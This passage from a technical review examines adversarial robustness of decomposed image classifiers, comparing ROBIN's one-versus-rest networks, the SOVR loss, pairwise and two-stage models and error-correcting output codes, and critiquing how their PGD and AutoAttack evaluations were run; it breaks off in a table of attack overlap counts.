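Recalibration can't help a component that is uncertain because its class is hard to distinguish from others. Adversarially trained networks do much worse on some classes than on others, even when all classes are equally common. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 71.9% accuracy on ships and 21.2% on cats against 20-step PGD. The classes it confused most were cat, dog, bird, deer and frog. They argue that these classes are more similar in appearance and meaning, so a small perturbation is more likely to turn one into another.

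Their network was trained on all ten labels, so the numbers don't transfer directly to binary components. But the cause they propose would affect a one-versus-rest model too. The cat network has to separate cats from dogs, deer and frogs within the same budget, and grouping these animals as "not a cat" doesn't move them further away. Fewer classes are close to ships. If both networks train equally well, the cat network will more often output scores close to zero on attacked images, and a moderately high score from any other network is then enough to change the label. A weak cat network also lowers accuracy on other classes, because it gives high scores to some dogs.

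The problem also occurs on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Adversarial training raised the average error on clean images from 20.9% to 32.2%, and the standard deviation of the error across classes rose from 15.7 to 17.8 points. The standard deviation fell relative to the average error, so part of its increase may be due to the higher error overall.

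Amerehi and Healy narrowed the spread to 16.8 points by adding extra outputs that record which transformation an image has gone through. They report that this change alone cut the error under a 40-step PGD attack from 70.3% to 32.7%. A 38-point gain from relabelling is large enough to suggest that the new outputs interfered with PGD, and Amerehi and Healy did not use a stronger attack to rule this out.

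Most other remedies give the hard classes more weight. With R_k for the robust loss on images of class k, they minimise

$$\sum_k w_k R_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

or, in the extreme case, only the largest R_k. Such weights make a single network spend more of its limited capacity on cats. Weighting ROBIN's ten losses in the same way would achieve almost nothing, because the networks share no parameters and each one minimises only its own loss. What could help is a larger network for cats, or a higher share of dogs among the cat network's negative images. Qian and colleagues gave all ten components the same architecture and the same training.

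### What K networks cost

Training on one adversarial image takes eleven forward and backward passes, ten for the PGD steps and one for the update. ROBIN repeats these for each component, which makes 110 passes for ten classes. The combined model has about ten times the parameters of the baseline and needs ten forward passes to classify an image. Attacks that go through all the components also take ten times as much compute, which limits how many steps and restarts an evaluator can run. One-versus-rest needs one network per class, so it would need 100 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

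The components can train in parallel, so with ten processors ROBIN takes about as long to train as one network, and no data has to pass between the processors. Qian and colleagues contrast this with ensembles whose members have to train together because a penalty keeps them different. They also argue that size alone doesn't add much robustness, since their multiclass ResNet-50 was about as robust as their multiclass ResNet-18 (44.4% and 43.7% against ten-step PGD at 8/255). This is only indirect evidence about ROBIN, which uses ten separate networks rather than one deeper one.

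A shared trunk takes much less computation. One set of early layers computes features for all the components, and each component adds only a small head, as in some ensembles built from code matrices. Classifying an image then takes about as much computation as it would with a single network. However, the heads all depend on the same features, so a perturbation that distorts those features can shift several scores at once. If ROBIN is hard to attack because its gradients are misaligned, a shared trunk could remove some of that benefit. The training attack also has to change. Either PGD runs through the trunk once for each head, which loses most of the savings in computation, or all heads train on the same altered image.

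An attack on the combined label needs only one altered image. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) similarly reduces the number of perturbations needed in boosting, where training adds weak classifiers one after another. Its direct approach searches for K − 1 perturbations per image, one towards each wrong class. A one-versus-all definition of error requires only one search, for a perturbation that produces any wrong label, but each weak classifier has to meet a stricter requirement.

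### TRADES and MART as training losses

Components don't have to use plain adversarial training. TRADES, a widely used variant, trains on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the outputs on the clean and the altered image:

$$L(h(x), y) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x), h(x')\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In a multiclass network the penalty covers all ten probabilities, while in a component it covers only yes and no. MART, another variant, reduces the penalty on images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. It also replaces the cross-entropy on the altered image with

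$$-\log p_y - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k\big)$$

where the second term penalises the strongest wrong class. With only two answers, the wrong one has probability 1 − p_y, so the second term equals the first. In a binary component, MART's extra term therefore only doubles the cross-entropy.

The results fit this. With ResNet-18 at 8/255, plain adversarial training gave ROBIN 80.5% clean accuracy and 44.8% robust accuracy against ten-step PGD. TRADES gave 79.3% and 46.7%, raising robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowering clean accuracy by 1.2. MART gave 76.1% and 44.8%, lowering clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. Qian and colleagues set λ to 1 for both methods and note that tuning might improve them. Kanai and colleagues use 6 for both, so ROBIN's components had a comparatively weak penalty. Qian and colleagues also suggest designing a loss specifically for binary components,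 but leave this as an open problem.

### A one-versus-rest loss in a single network

Kanai and colleagues keep a single network with K outputs and change the loss. They treat each logit as the score of its own yes-or-no classifier and add up the binary losses:

$$L_{OVR} = \log(1 + e^{-z_y}) + \sum_{k \ne y} \log(1 + e^{z_k})$$

This is the same loss that ROBIN's components minimise, except that all K classifiers share their layers and train on one altered image.

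Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so it is small whenever the true logit is far enough above the others, even if all of them are positive. The one-versus-rest loss is small only if the true logit is well above zero and every other logit is well below it. Using a simplified model in which training moves the logits directly, Kanai and colleagues show that the logit margin, the gap between the true logit and the largest wrong one, becomes about twice as large under the one-versus-rest loss. Late in training, this loss raises the true logit at a rate of about e^(−z_y) and lowers each wrong logit at a rate of about e^(z_k). The true logit therefore grows like log t and the wrong ones fall like −log t, so the margin is about 2 log t. Under cross-entropy, the margin m grows at a rate proportional to e^(−m), so it reaches only about log t. In real adversarial training,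 the one-versus-rest margins were between 1.56 times (CIFAR-100) and 1.87 times (CIFAR-10) as large as the cross-entropy margins.

Doubling all the logits doubles every margin without changing any labels, but it also doubles an attacker's effect on the logits, so a larger margin doesn't by itself make a model more robust. Kanai and colleagues therefore compared the margins with the size of the logits' gradients, which indicates how far a perturbation can move the logits. The gradients were about as large as after ordinary adversarial training, so most of the extra margin doesn't seem to come from scaling. This check uses gradients at individual images, so it estimates robustness but doesn't certify it.

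Applying the loss to every image led to overfitting. As the loss was applied to more of each batch, the margins kept increasing, but so did the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The best results on CIFAR-10 came from applying it only to the 40% of images with the smallest margins and keeping cross-entropy for the rest. Kanai and colleagues call this version SOVR. It reuses the adversarial images already generated for training, so the only extra computation is sorting each batch by margin.

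They tested SOVR against ordinary adversarial training, MART and GAIRAT, a method that gives more weight to images that PGD fools in few steps. All the models are ResNet-18s with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the numbers are averages over three training runs:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 81.6% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
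| MART | 78.3% | 54.0% | 46.9% |
| GAIRAT | 78.7% | 62.0% | 37.7% |
| SOVR | 81.9% | 50.9% | 49.4% |

The four methods rank in opposite orders under PGD and AutoAttack. GAIRAT leads by eight points under PGD but comes last by more than nine under AutoAttack, while SOVR is worst under PGD and best under AutoAttack. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that training on one kind of attack can overfit to it, and recommends measuring robustness with a combination of attacks. The warning also applies to ROBIN, because its components are trained on PGD, and Qian and colleagues evaluated it with PGD and one other gradient-based attack.

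SOVR's gain of 1.4 points over ordinary adversarial training is small, but it is several times the standard deviation between training runs (0.2 to 0.3 points). The gain was 1.2 points with a larger network, 2.9 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. TRADES reached 48.8% on CIFAR-10, and combining it with SOVR raised this to 49.8%. Kanai and colleagues chose when to stop training by robust accuracy on the test set, which makes the absolute numbers somewhat optimistic.

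SOVR's gain on CIFAR-10 is similar to ROBIN's reported gains on its ResNets, although the two studies used different attacks. SOVR needs one network instead of ten, and it holds up against AutoAttack. Part of ROBIN's advantage may therefore come from the binary loss rather than the separate networks. To test this, someone would have to compare ROBIN with a single network trained on the same one-versus-rest loss, using equally strong attacks on both.

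## Choosing another decomposition: pairwise classifiers, two-stage models and code matrices

In ROBIN, each component separates one class from the other nine. Other decompositions split the classes more evenly or arrange the components in a sequence. They also change how many components an attacker has to fool, which in some designs is only one.

### Pairwise classifiers

Each of the 45 components in a pairwise CIFAR-10 model is trained on the 10,000 images from its two classes. Only nine components are trained on cat images, so when the model classifies a picture of a cat, 36 of the 45 votes come from components trained without any.

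Suppose all nine cat components vote correctly, and each of the other 36 votes for whichever of its two classes looks more like a cat. Dog, the most similar class, gets eight votes, the next most similar gets seven, and so on down to zero. Flipping the cat-dog component changes the count from 9–8 for cat to 9–8 for dog. As in the four-class example, one wrong answer is enough to change the prediction, and it comes from a component whose two classes are especially hard to tell apart.

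Dog would be further behind if the other components spread their 36 votes evenly, with four for each wrong class. Flipping the cat-dog component would make the count 8–5 in cat's favour, and the attacker would need four more votes for dog. These could come from components such as dog-ship, which was adversarially trained on altered pictures of dogs and ships but not of cats, and so may be easy to flip.

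Vote counts give PGD no useful gradient, so a common alternative is to add up probabilities. If r_ij is the probability that the component for classes i and j gives to class i, the score of class i is

$$S_i = \sum_{j \ne i} r_{ij}$$

and the class with the highest score is the label. This sum is smooth, but it loses a guarantee. Under voting, the true class always wins if its nine components are right. Under the sum it can lose. Suppose each of the nine cat components gives cat a probability of 0.8, and each of the eight components that compare dog with a class other than cat gives dog 0.95. Cat scores 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 and dog scores 0.2 + 8 × 0.95 = 7.8. The label is dog, although every component trained on cats is right. Neural networks often give confident answers on images unlike their training data, so this could happen even without an attack.

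Gupta and Amin (2020), in *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*, combined pairwise ResNet-18s with this sum, without adversarial training. Their pairwise model classified 68.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 71.3% for one-versus-rest, even though it had 45 networks and the one-versus-rest model had ten. (Both are far below the roughly 95% that a single modern network reaches, and Gupta and Amin ask readers to compare only the decompositions with each other.)

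On MNIST, the ranking of decompositions depended on the type of component classifier. With support vector machines, the pairwise model was the best of the five decompositions compared, at 98.0%. With convolutional networks it reached 94.5%, four points below one-versus-rest. Even a simple classifier such as a support vector machine can easily separate two digits, which favours the pairwise model. Deep networks benefit less from the easier tasks, so the 36 components that weren't trained on the image's class probably lower accuracy more than the easier tasks raise it.

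Qian and colleagues also tried a pairwise model and dropped it because its clean accuracy fell considerably, but they give no figures. Gupta and Amin's pairwise model had a robust accuracy of 0.1% at an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and zero at 8/255. This is weak evidence about the pairwise design, because the model was trained without attacks and networks trained that way usually do this badly. Neither paper gives a robust accuracy for an adversarially trained pairwise model.

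### Two-stage models

Qian and colleagues also tested a two-stage model. The first network classifies an image as an animal or an object. Images classified as animals go to a second network that distinguishes six animal classes, and the rest go to a third that distinguishes four object classes. The second and third networks each train only on images from their own group. All three are ResNet-18s, adversarially trained with ten PGD steps and an l-2 budget of 0.5.

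They attacked the first stage alone, the relevant second-stage network alone, and the first stage and then, if that attack failed, the second. These simple attacks lowered robust accuracy below that of a single ten-class network.

A dog picture gets the right label only if both stages are right. If the first stage says "object", the picture goes to a network that has no label for dogs, so the answer is wrong whatever that network outputs. Let A be the set of images on which some allowed perturbation fools the first stage, and B the set on which some allowed perturbation fools the relevant second-stage network. The robust error of the whole model is then exactly

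$$R = P(A \cup B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \cap B)$$

The attacker never has to fool both stages with the same perturbation, so separate attacks on the two stages would find every failure if each attack were perfect. Every wrong answer from either stage changes the label, whereas a component of a one-versus-rest model can be wrong without changing it.

A single ten-class network can also fail in two ways, by confusing a dog with a truck or with a cat. Both failures probably tend to occur on the same images, the ones with a low score for the true class. Networks trained separately are more likely to fail on different images. This helps when the networks vote, but it raises the total error of a two-stage model, which needs both stages to be right. Suppose the first stage fails on 8% of images and the second on 34%. If the 8% lie entirely within the 34%, the model keeps 66% robust accuracy. If the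 two sets don't overlap, it keeps 58%. Qian and colleagues' single ResNet-18 kept 61.7% at this budget, so the overlap alone could decide whether the two-stage model does better.

The second stage may also gain little from having fewer labels, because the six animals include the classes that adversarially trained networks confuse most. In Qian and colleagues' class-count experiment, going from ten labels to six made little difference to robust accuracy.

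They also tried a first-stage split between the first five classes in the dataset's order (airplane, car, bird, cat and deer) and the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). This split separates cats from dogs, deer from horses, and cars from trucks, so the first stage has to draw some of the hardest boundaries itself. Attacks on the first stage were much more effective than with the animal-object split, and the overall robust accuracy was lower.

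### How many errors a code can correct

A two-stage model fails if any network it uses is wrong. A code matrix can tolerate several wrong components, provided that its rows are far enough apart. The *Hamming distance* between two bit strings is the number of places in which they differ. Let d be the smallest Hamming distance between any two rows of the matrix. If e components are wrong, the output string is at distance e from the true row and at least d − e from every other row. The true row is certain to be the nearest as long as e is smaller than d − e, which means

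$$e \le \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

In a one-versus-rest matrix, the rows for any two classes, such as 1000000000 and 0100000000, differ in two places, so the minimum distance d is 2 and the code corrects no errors. ROBIN can still recover from some errors because it compares scores instead of bits. A 16-bit code with d = 8 corrects three errors. Four errors in the wrong places produce a tie, and five can make another row the nearest.

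Correcting errors also improves the guarantee for the combined model. If the code corrects t errors, the combined model can fail on an image only if at least t + 1 components are not robustly right on it. Dividing the total number of component failures by t + 1 gives

$$R(\text{combined}) \le \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n}{t+1}$$

For 16 components with a robust error of 4% each and t = 3, the bound is 16%, compared with 40% for ten one-versus-rest components with the same individual error. But the tasks in a code are harder. One component might have to separate cats, horses and trucks from dogs, deer and cars, and so defend several difficult boundaries at once. If the robust error were 25% for each of the 16 components, the bound would be 100%, which guarantees nothing.

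Making the code longer doesn't remove this limit. With ten classes, a column can separate at most 25 of the 45 pairs, which it does by splitting the classes five and five. The average distance between rows of an n-bit code is therefore at most 25n/45, or about 0.56n, and the smallest distance can't exceed the average. For n = 16 the smallest distance is at most 8, so a 16-bit code with d = 8 is the best possible. At any length, flipping about 28% of the components is enough to tie some wrong row with the true one.

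Designing a code means choosing its columns. Ten classes allow 511 different columns, because two of the 1,024 ten-bit strings put all classes on the same side, and the remaining 1,022 form pairs that define the same task with the sides swapped. Gupta and Amin choose up to 20 of these columns by integer programming, an exact optimisation method for yes-or-no decisions. Their program maximises the smallest distance between rows and excludes pairs of columns that are too similar, because two components that learn nearly the same task tend to make the same mistakes.

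There are 11,475 such pairs, and each one needs a constraint. Gupta and Amin reduce this number by finding groups in which every column is too similar to every other. The code can include at most one column from each group, so one constraint per group replaces the pairwise ones. This leaves 695 constraints. The solver found a 20-column code with d = 10, which corrects four errors, and proved that no permitted selection does better. Gupta and Amin's largest example has 18 classes and 131,071 possible columns. The number of possible columns doubles with each extra class, so a task with 100 classes would need a different method.

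### When one perturbation flips several components

The usual argument for error-correcting codes assumes that errors are roughly random. Suppose each of 16 components is wrong on 10% of images, independently of the others. Four or more are wrong on only 6.8% of images, and a code with d = 8 corrects the errors on the rest. If the errors instead always come in groups of four, four components are wrong on 40% of images, even though each component is as accurate as before. An attacker looks for perturbations that produce such groups, so robust accuracy depends on how easily one perturbation can fool several components.

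Gupta and Amin tried to measure how dependent the components' errors are. For each pair of components, they divided the number of images that both get wrong by the number that both get wrong or both get right. This ratio was almost ten times as high on adversarial images as on clean ones. But it also rises when the components make more mistakes. For two independent components with error rate p, it equals p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is 1.2% for p = 10% and 15.5% for p = 30%. The increase therefore doesn't prove that the components' errors had become more dependent.

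Their codes nevertheless did better under attack than the other decompositions. None of these CIFAR-10 models had adversarial training, and the attack was PGD with 30 steps:

| Model | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| One-versus-rest | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Random code | 24.2% | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| Optimised code | 24.0% | 19.2% | 16.5% |
| Same networks trained together as one multiclass model | 15.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

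The model in the last row combines 20 ResNet-18s through the optimised code, but they are trained together on the ten-class task. It has the same size and architecture as the optimised code model, so size can't explain the difference.

A weak attack might explain some of this result. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the optimised code's accuracy by less than eight points, whereas the multiclass model loses nearly all of its accuracy. Gupta and Amin attack the same smooth score that the model uses for classification, which avoids the zero gradient of a bit count. But this score sums probabilities, so a component with a very large logit contributes almost no gradient. PGD was still able to reduce the accuracy of the pairwise and one-versus-rest models to zero, so this problem may matter mainly when the attack has to change many components at once.

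A large minimum distance also didn't guarantee the best result. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the random code kept 16.3% and the optimised one 4.8%. All rows of the optimised code were 10 bits apart, while those of the random code were 8 to 14 bits apart. Gupta and Amin suggest giving similar classes more distant rows, but this requires a good measure of how similar two classes are.

### Independent components and shared layers

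In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested whether components are harder to fool at the same time if they share no layers. They used a random 16-bit code with d = 8. Each component was a small network with eleven convolutional layers and one output. In one version, all 16 networks were separate. In the others, groups of two or four components shared the first nine convolutional layers but had their own final layers. Verma and Swami's earlier coded ensemble, which stronger attacks later broke, also shared layers within groups of four.

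Philippon and Gagné write the bits as −1 and +1. With a_mj for bit j of class m and z_j for the score of component j, the score of class m is

$$h_m = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{mj} \tanh(z_j)$$

The tanh function squeezes each component's score to between −1 and 1. If all the squeezed scores are close to these limits, h_m is about n minus twice the Hamming distance, so the class with the nearest row scores highest. Otherwise, the error-correction rule no longer holds. For example, if two rows differ in eight places, seven of those components may be right with squeezed scores of magnitude 0.1, and one wrong with magnitude 1. The seven correct components add up to only 0.7, so the wrong class scores higher, although a hard bit count would have corrected the error.

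Philippon and Gagné first trained the models without attacks. They then tested them on CIFAR-10 with 200-step PGD and an l-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255:

| Components sharing early layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| Groups of two | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| Groups of four | 88.5% | 1.4% |

Sharing layers raised clean accuracy slightly but removed most of the robustness. Using 16 networks isn't enough for robustness by itself, since the accuracy of an ensemble of 16 ordinary ten-class networks fell to almost zero under the strongest attacks.

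They also counted how many components each attack flipped. When components shared layers, the most common number was the code's minimum distance (eight for the 16-bit code), which is enough to turn the output string into another class's row. With separate networks, attacks usually flipped fewer components, closer to the four needed for a tie. These counts fit the idea that shared layers let one perturbation flip many components at once.

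Longer codes didn't help. With separate networks, the 32-bit and 64-bit codes had robust accuracies of 25.0% and 23.6% under the strongest l-infinity attack, even though they can correct seven and fifteen errors. With an l-2 budget of 1, robust accuracy fell from 27.0% for 16 bits to 20.9% for 32 and 16.3% for 64. Philippon and Gagné think this is because the tasks in the longer codes are more alike. Any two columns of their 16-bit code differ for at least three classes, while they require a difference for only one class in the 64-bit code. The advantage of codes was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the separate 16-bit model had 29.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.06, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary 16-network ensemble.

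### One perturbation for each component or for the ensemble

Adversarial training of a coded ensemble can attack each component separately or attack the final label. Philippon and Gagné compared the two using their 16 separate networks:

| Training attack aimed at | PGD steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each component | 2 | 80.7% | 41.6% |
| Each component | 5 | 75.2% | 44.2% |
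| Whole ensemble | 2 | 80.5% | 34.2% |
| Whole ensemble | 5 | 78.2% | 36.4% |
| Whole ensemble | 10 | 77.5% | 34.8% |

With two PGD steps, the models had almost the same clean accuracy, but attacking each component during training gave 7.4 points more robust accuracy than attacking the ensemble. Both methods take about the same amount of computation, since every PGD step on the ensemble also computes gradients through all 16 networks. Taking more steps against the ensemble didn't eliminate the difference.

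An attack on the ensemble can succeed by fooling only a few components. The rest then train on images that are altered but not adversarial for them, so they learn less about resisting attacks. Separate perturbations give every component its own hard examples. Andriushchenko and Hein made the same choice for their trees, partly because they saw no way to optimise the shared objective exactly. Some of this training may go to perturbations that wouldn't change the label, but Philippon and Gagné's combined model still benefited. Their result supports training ROBIN's components separately, although ROBIN uses a different decomposition.

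The difference is too large to be explained by the random choice of test images. Philippon and Gagné attacked 2,000 of the 10,000 test images, which gives each robust accuracy a margin of error of about two percentage points. They don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

But their attacks may have missed many adversarial examples. Under ordinary PGD, the separately trained 16-bit model without adversarial training had 41.1% accuracy. Keeping the last successful perturbation instead of the final one lowered this to 26.4%, so on about 15% of the images, PGD had found an adversarial example and then moved away from it. Each step was a third of the perturbation budget, which is large for a 200-step attack, and smaller steps might have found more adversarial examples.

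The attacks were also untargeted, with no separate attack towards each of the nine wrong classes. Each wrong class requires flipping a different set of components, so PGD can easily move towards a class it can't reach and miss one it could. Philippon and Gagné tried both cross-entropy and the margin loss, and removed the tanh in some attacks to avoid vanishing gradients. To check for gradient masking, they raised the budget to 0.08. Accuracy fell to about zero, but this doesn't rule out masking.

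The comparison also lacks a single network with adversarial training. Qian and colleagues' single networks kept between 30.6% accuracy (a small convolutional network) and 44.4% (ResNet-50) at nearly the same budget, although against a weaker ten-step attack. The coded ensemble's 41.6% is 11 points above the small network and 2.8 points below ResNet-50, so whether it is an improvement depends on which network is the fairer comparison.

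### Training all components together

*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2021) reports a much larger gain with a design whose components share most of their layers. The model has 30 components built on ResNet-20, a small network with nine residual blocks. All components share the first eight blocks, and each has its own ninth block. They also share the final linear layer, which turns a component's features into its score.

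The components train together on the sum of their binary losses plus a term meant to keep them different. In its original form, this term passes one component's features through another component's final layer and rewards an uncertain prediction, so features useful to one component should be of little use to the others. Once all components share the same final layer, however, the term no longer compares two components and only rewards each one for less confident predictions. Song and colleagues recognise this as label smoothing, a common way to prevent overconfidence. Removing the term from a ten-component model lowered accuracy under PGD from 41.2% to 17.0%.

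They choose the code by simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective, to find rows that are far apart and columns that divide the classes differently. To test the second requirement, they built a 30-column code from 15 columns and their complements. The rows were still far apart, but every task appeared twice, the second time with its two sides swapped. Accuracy under PGD fell from 71.6% to 31.1%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. The number of errors a code can correct is a poor guide to robustness if an attack that fools one classifier also fools its duplicate.

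For adversarial training, Song and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and aimed the attack at the whole ensemble. They tested the models on CIFAR-10 with 200 PGD steps and an l-infinity budget of 0.03. Under this attack, a single ResNet-20 had 10.9% accuracy after ordinary training and 51.9% after adversarial training. The 30-component model had 59.6% without adversarial training and 69.4% with it. Song and colleagues describe the difference between the two adversarially trained models as an improvement of about 18 percentage points.

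These figures are hard to believe. Song and colleagues also tested the 30-component model without adversarial training at a larger perturbation budget of 0.04, and its accuracy under attack was 71.6%, twelve points higher than at 0.03. Every perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.04, so true robust accuracy can't be higher at 0.04. Unless the two tests used different trained models or very different images, the attack at 0.04 missed adversarial examples for at least 12% of the images. The attack at 0.03 may also have missed many.

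Other tests covered more kinds of attack, including the Carlini-Wagner attack and one that changes a single pixel at a time, but only on models without adversarial training. The claimed 18-point gain was measured only with PGD. In a separate test, an attack aimed at the components' scores did even less damage, leaving accuracy at 79.1% with a budget of 0.04. Song and colleagues suspect that they didn't tune this attack well and leave stronger attacks to future work. When Philippon and Gagné trained a coded ensemble with attacks on the whole ensemble, as Song and colleagues do, it kept at most 36.4% accuracy. Their networks were different, but such a large gap is another reason to doubt the 69.4%.

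The two papers also disagree about sharing layers. Without sharing, Song and colleagues' model grew from about 0.5 million to 8.2 million parameters, and its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 79.2% on clean images and from 71.6% to 51.1% under PGD. They attribute the drops to overfitting, which could explain the one on clean images. The drop under PGD is less informative because the 71.6% comes from the same test that missed so many adversarial examples. Philippon and Gagné's attacks also had weaknesses, but they were strong enough to reduce the accuracy of the model with the most sharing to 1.4%, so their result in favour of separate components is more credible.

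## Designing an attack on the combined model

An attack on a one-versus-rest model succeeds on an image of class y once any wrong class scores higher than the true one. If s_k is the raw score of component k, the attacker is looking for an altered image x′ with

$$\max_{k \ne y} s_k(x') - s_y(x') > 0$$

This is the usual margin, but its two terms come from separately trained networks. Qian and colleagues tried six attacks on ROBIN, and the same model's measured robust accuracy varied by almost ten points depending on the attack.

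### ROBIN's six attacks

All six attacks run PGD and differ in how they use the components' gradients. The names come from the paper, which calls the components "arms". These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Attack | What PGD does | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax top 2 | Applies a softmax to the two highest scores and raises the cross-entropy | 54.4% |
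| Highest arm | Attacks only the component with the highest score | 53.2% |
| Average gradient | Follows the average gradient of all ten components, to lower the true class's score and raise the other nine | 51.0% |
| Top 2 | Follows the average gradient of the two highest-scoring components, to lower the first and raise the second | 49.9% |
| Best arm | Attacks each of the ten components separately and keeps any perturbation that changes the combined label | 46.7% |
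| Softmax | Applies a softmax to all ten scores and raises the cross-entropy | 44.8% |

Softmax is only 1.8 points stronger than best arm. Qian and colleagues infer from this that an attacker gains little from access to several components at once. But best arm gets ten attempts at each image, while softmax gets one. A fairer comparison is with highest arm, which also gets one attempt. On a correctly classified image, highest arm lowers the true class's score and ignores the other components. Softmax is 8.4 points stronger than highest arm.

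Average gradient uses all ten components but still does much worse than softmax, because its objective increases with every wrong score although only the highest one matters. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a score of 1.0 and all nine wrong classes 0.5. The label is still right, but the ten binary losses add up to 9.1 because nine components have wrongly positive scores. Another perturbation gives the true class 1.0, one wrong class 1.5 and the other eight −4. The label is now wrong, but the losses add up to only 2.2. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even an optimiser that always found the maximum could miss an adversarial example. They found inconsistent losses in several of the defence evaluations they examined.

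The two attacks on the top two components ought to be almost the same attack. With only two scores, the gradient of the softmax cross-entropy is

$$(1 - p_y)\,(\nabla s_r - \nabla s_y)$$

where r is the rival, the wrong class with the highest score. The factor in front doesn't change the direction, so this is the same step as averaging the gradients of s_r and −s_y. The reported results nevertheless differ by 4.5 points. At least one of the two attacks must have used something other than raw scores, such as loss gradients or probabilities, or chosen its two components differently.

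The l-2 results contain another hint. Top 2 and average gradient differ there by less than 0.1 points at all four budgets tested, as if the other eight components contributed almost nothing to the average. That would happen if the attack averaged the gradients of the binary losses, because a component that confidently answers "no" has a tiny loss gradient. (The paper reports the main l-2 results for ResNet-18 under a budget of 0.5 in one place and 1.0 in another. This doesn't affect the comparison between attacks.)

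Qian and colleagues also attacked a single multiclass network and tested the resulting images on ROBIN. ROBIN's accuracy was 63.5%, or 72.6% when the attack targeted the class ROBIN ranked second. They take this to suggest that similar architectures may be crucial for transfer. But Mądry and colleagues' results showed that attacks can transfer poorly even between separately trained copies of the same network. A weak transfer attack is therefore little evidence that ROBIN is unusual, and an attacker who has ROBIN's weights has no reason to use a transfer attack.

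### Do misaligned gradients protect the model?

Qian and colleagues attribute ROBIN's robustness to the directions of its components' gradients. They compare these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For each image, they compare the gradient of the true component's loss with the gradients of the nine other components' losses and record the largest cosine, which they call the coherence. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the coherence averages about 0.2. They conclude that the gradients are almost orthogonal and that an attacker would mostly be unable to influence several components significantly.

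A short calculation shows why this doesn't follow. Let g_y = −∇s_y be the direction that lowers the true class's score fastest, and g_r = ∇s_r the direction that raises the rival's score fastest. These are also the directions that raise the two components' losses. Assume that both have length 1, and let c be their cosine. The gradient of the margin s_r − s_y is g_y + g_r, and its length is

$$\|g_y + g_r\| = \sqrt{1 + 1 + 2c} = \sqrt{2 + 2c}$$

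For a small l-2 perturbation, this is how far the best joint attack moves the margin per unit of budget. An attack along g_y alone changes the true score by 1 and the rival's score by c, so it moves the margin by 1 + c.

| Cosine c | Attack on one component | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the direction that lowers the true score is at right angles to the direction that raises the rival's score, the attacker can step diagonally between them. The true score then falls by 0.71 and the rival's rises by 0.71, so the margin shrinks by 1.41. Only nearly opposite directions would stop the attack, because any step that lowered the true score would then lower the rival's score by almost as much.

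At a cosine of 0.2, a joint attack moves the margin 29% further than an attack on one component. With perfectly aligned gradients, it would have no advantage. Low alignment therefore can't explain why softmax was only slightly stronger than best arm. It does help the defender somewhat, because the joint attack moves the margin by 1.55, which is 23% less than the 2 it would achieve with perfectly aligned gradients.

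The protection would be greater in a model where the attacker had to fool many components. If n unit gradients are at right angles to each other, a unit step that treats them equally changes each score by only 1/√n. In some coded ensembles the attacker must fool four components, so the step changes each score half as much as it would if the attacker targeted that component alone. In a one-versus-rest model, fooling two components is always enough.

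A cosine of 0.2 also means that ROBIN's components share more of their adversarial directions than chance would produce. Two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, and the largest of nine such values is usually around 0.03.

Qian and colleagues compare ROBIN with an ensemble of five multiclass networks, which has a much higher coherence. Similar gradients are to be expected in that ensemble, because all five networks learn the same task. The robustness results, however, compare ROBIN with a single multiclass network. That network also has ten logits, each with its own gradient, and the paper doesn't report the cosines between these gradients, which could be as low as ROBIN's.

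A more useful quantity for both models is the margin's size divided by the length of its gradient:

$$\frac{s_y - s_r}{\|\nabla (s_r - s_y)\|}$$

This estimates how far the image is from the decision boundary, accounting for both the sizes of the gradients and the angle between them. For an l-infinity budget, the length is the sum of the absolute values. The estimate is local, so a long attack can do better or worse than it predicts. If ROBIN's geometry makes it robust, these distances should be larger for ROBIN than for the single network.

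Qian and colleagues also cite the overlap between their two strongest attacks. In the l-2 setting, best arm succeeded on 3,263 test images and softmax on 3,641, with 3,259 in common. But these counts probably include images that the model got wrong before any attack, because they match the reported robust accuracies on 10,000 images. The model's clean accuracy is 86.9%, so it misclassifies about 1,310 of those 10,000 images without any perturbation.

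| | Reported | After subtracting about 1,310 clean errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm | 3,263 | 1,950 |
| Softmax | 3,641 | 2,330 |
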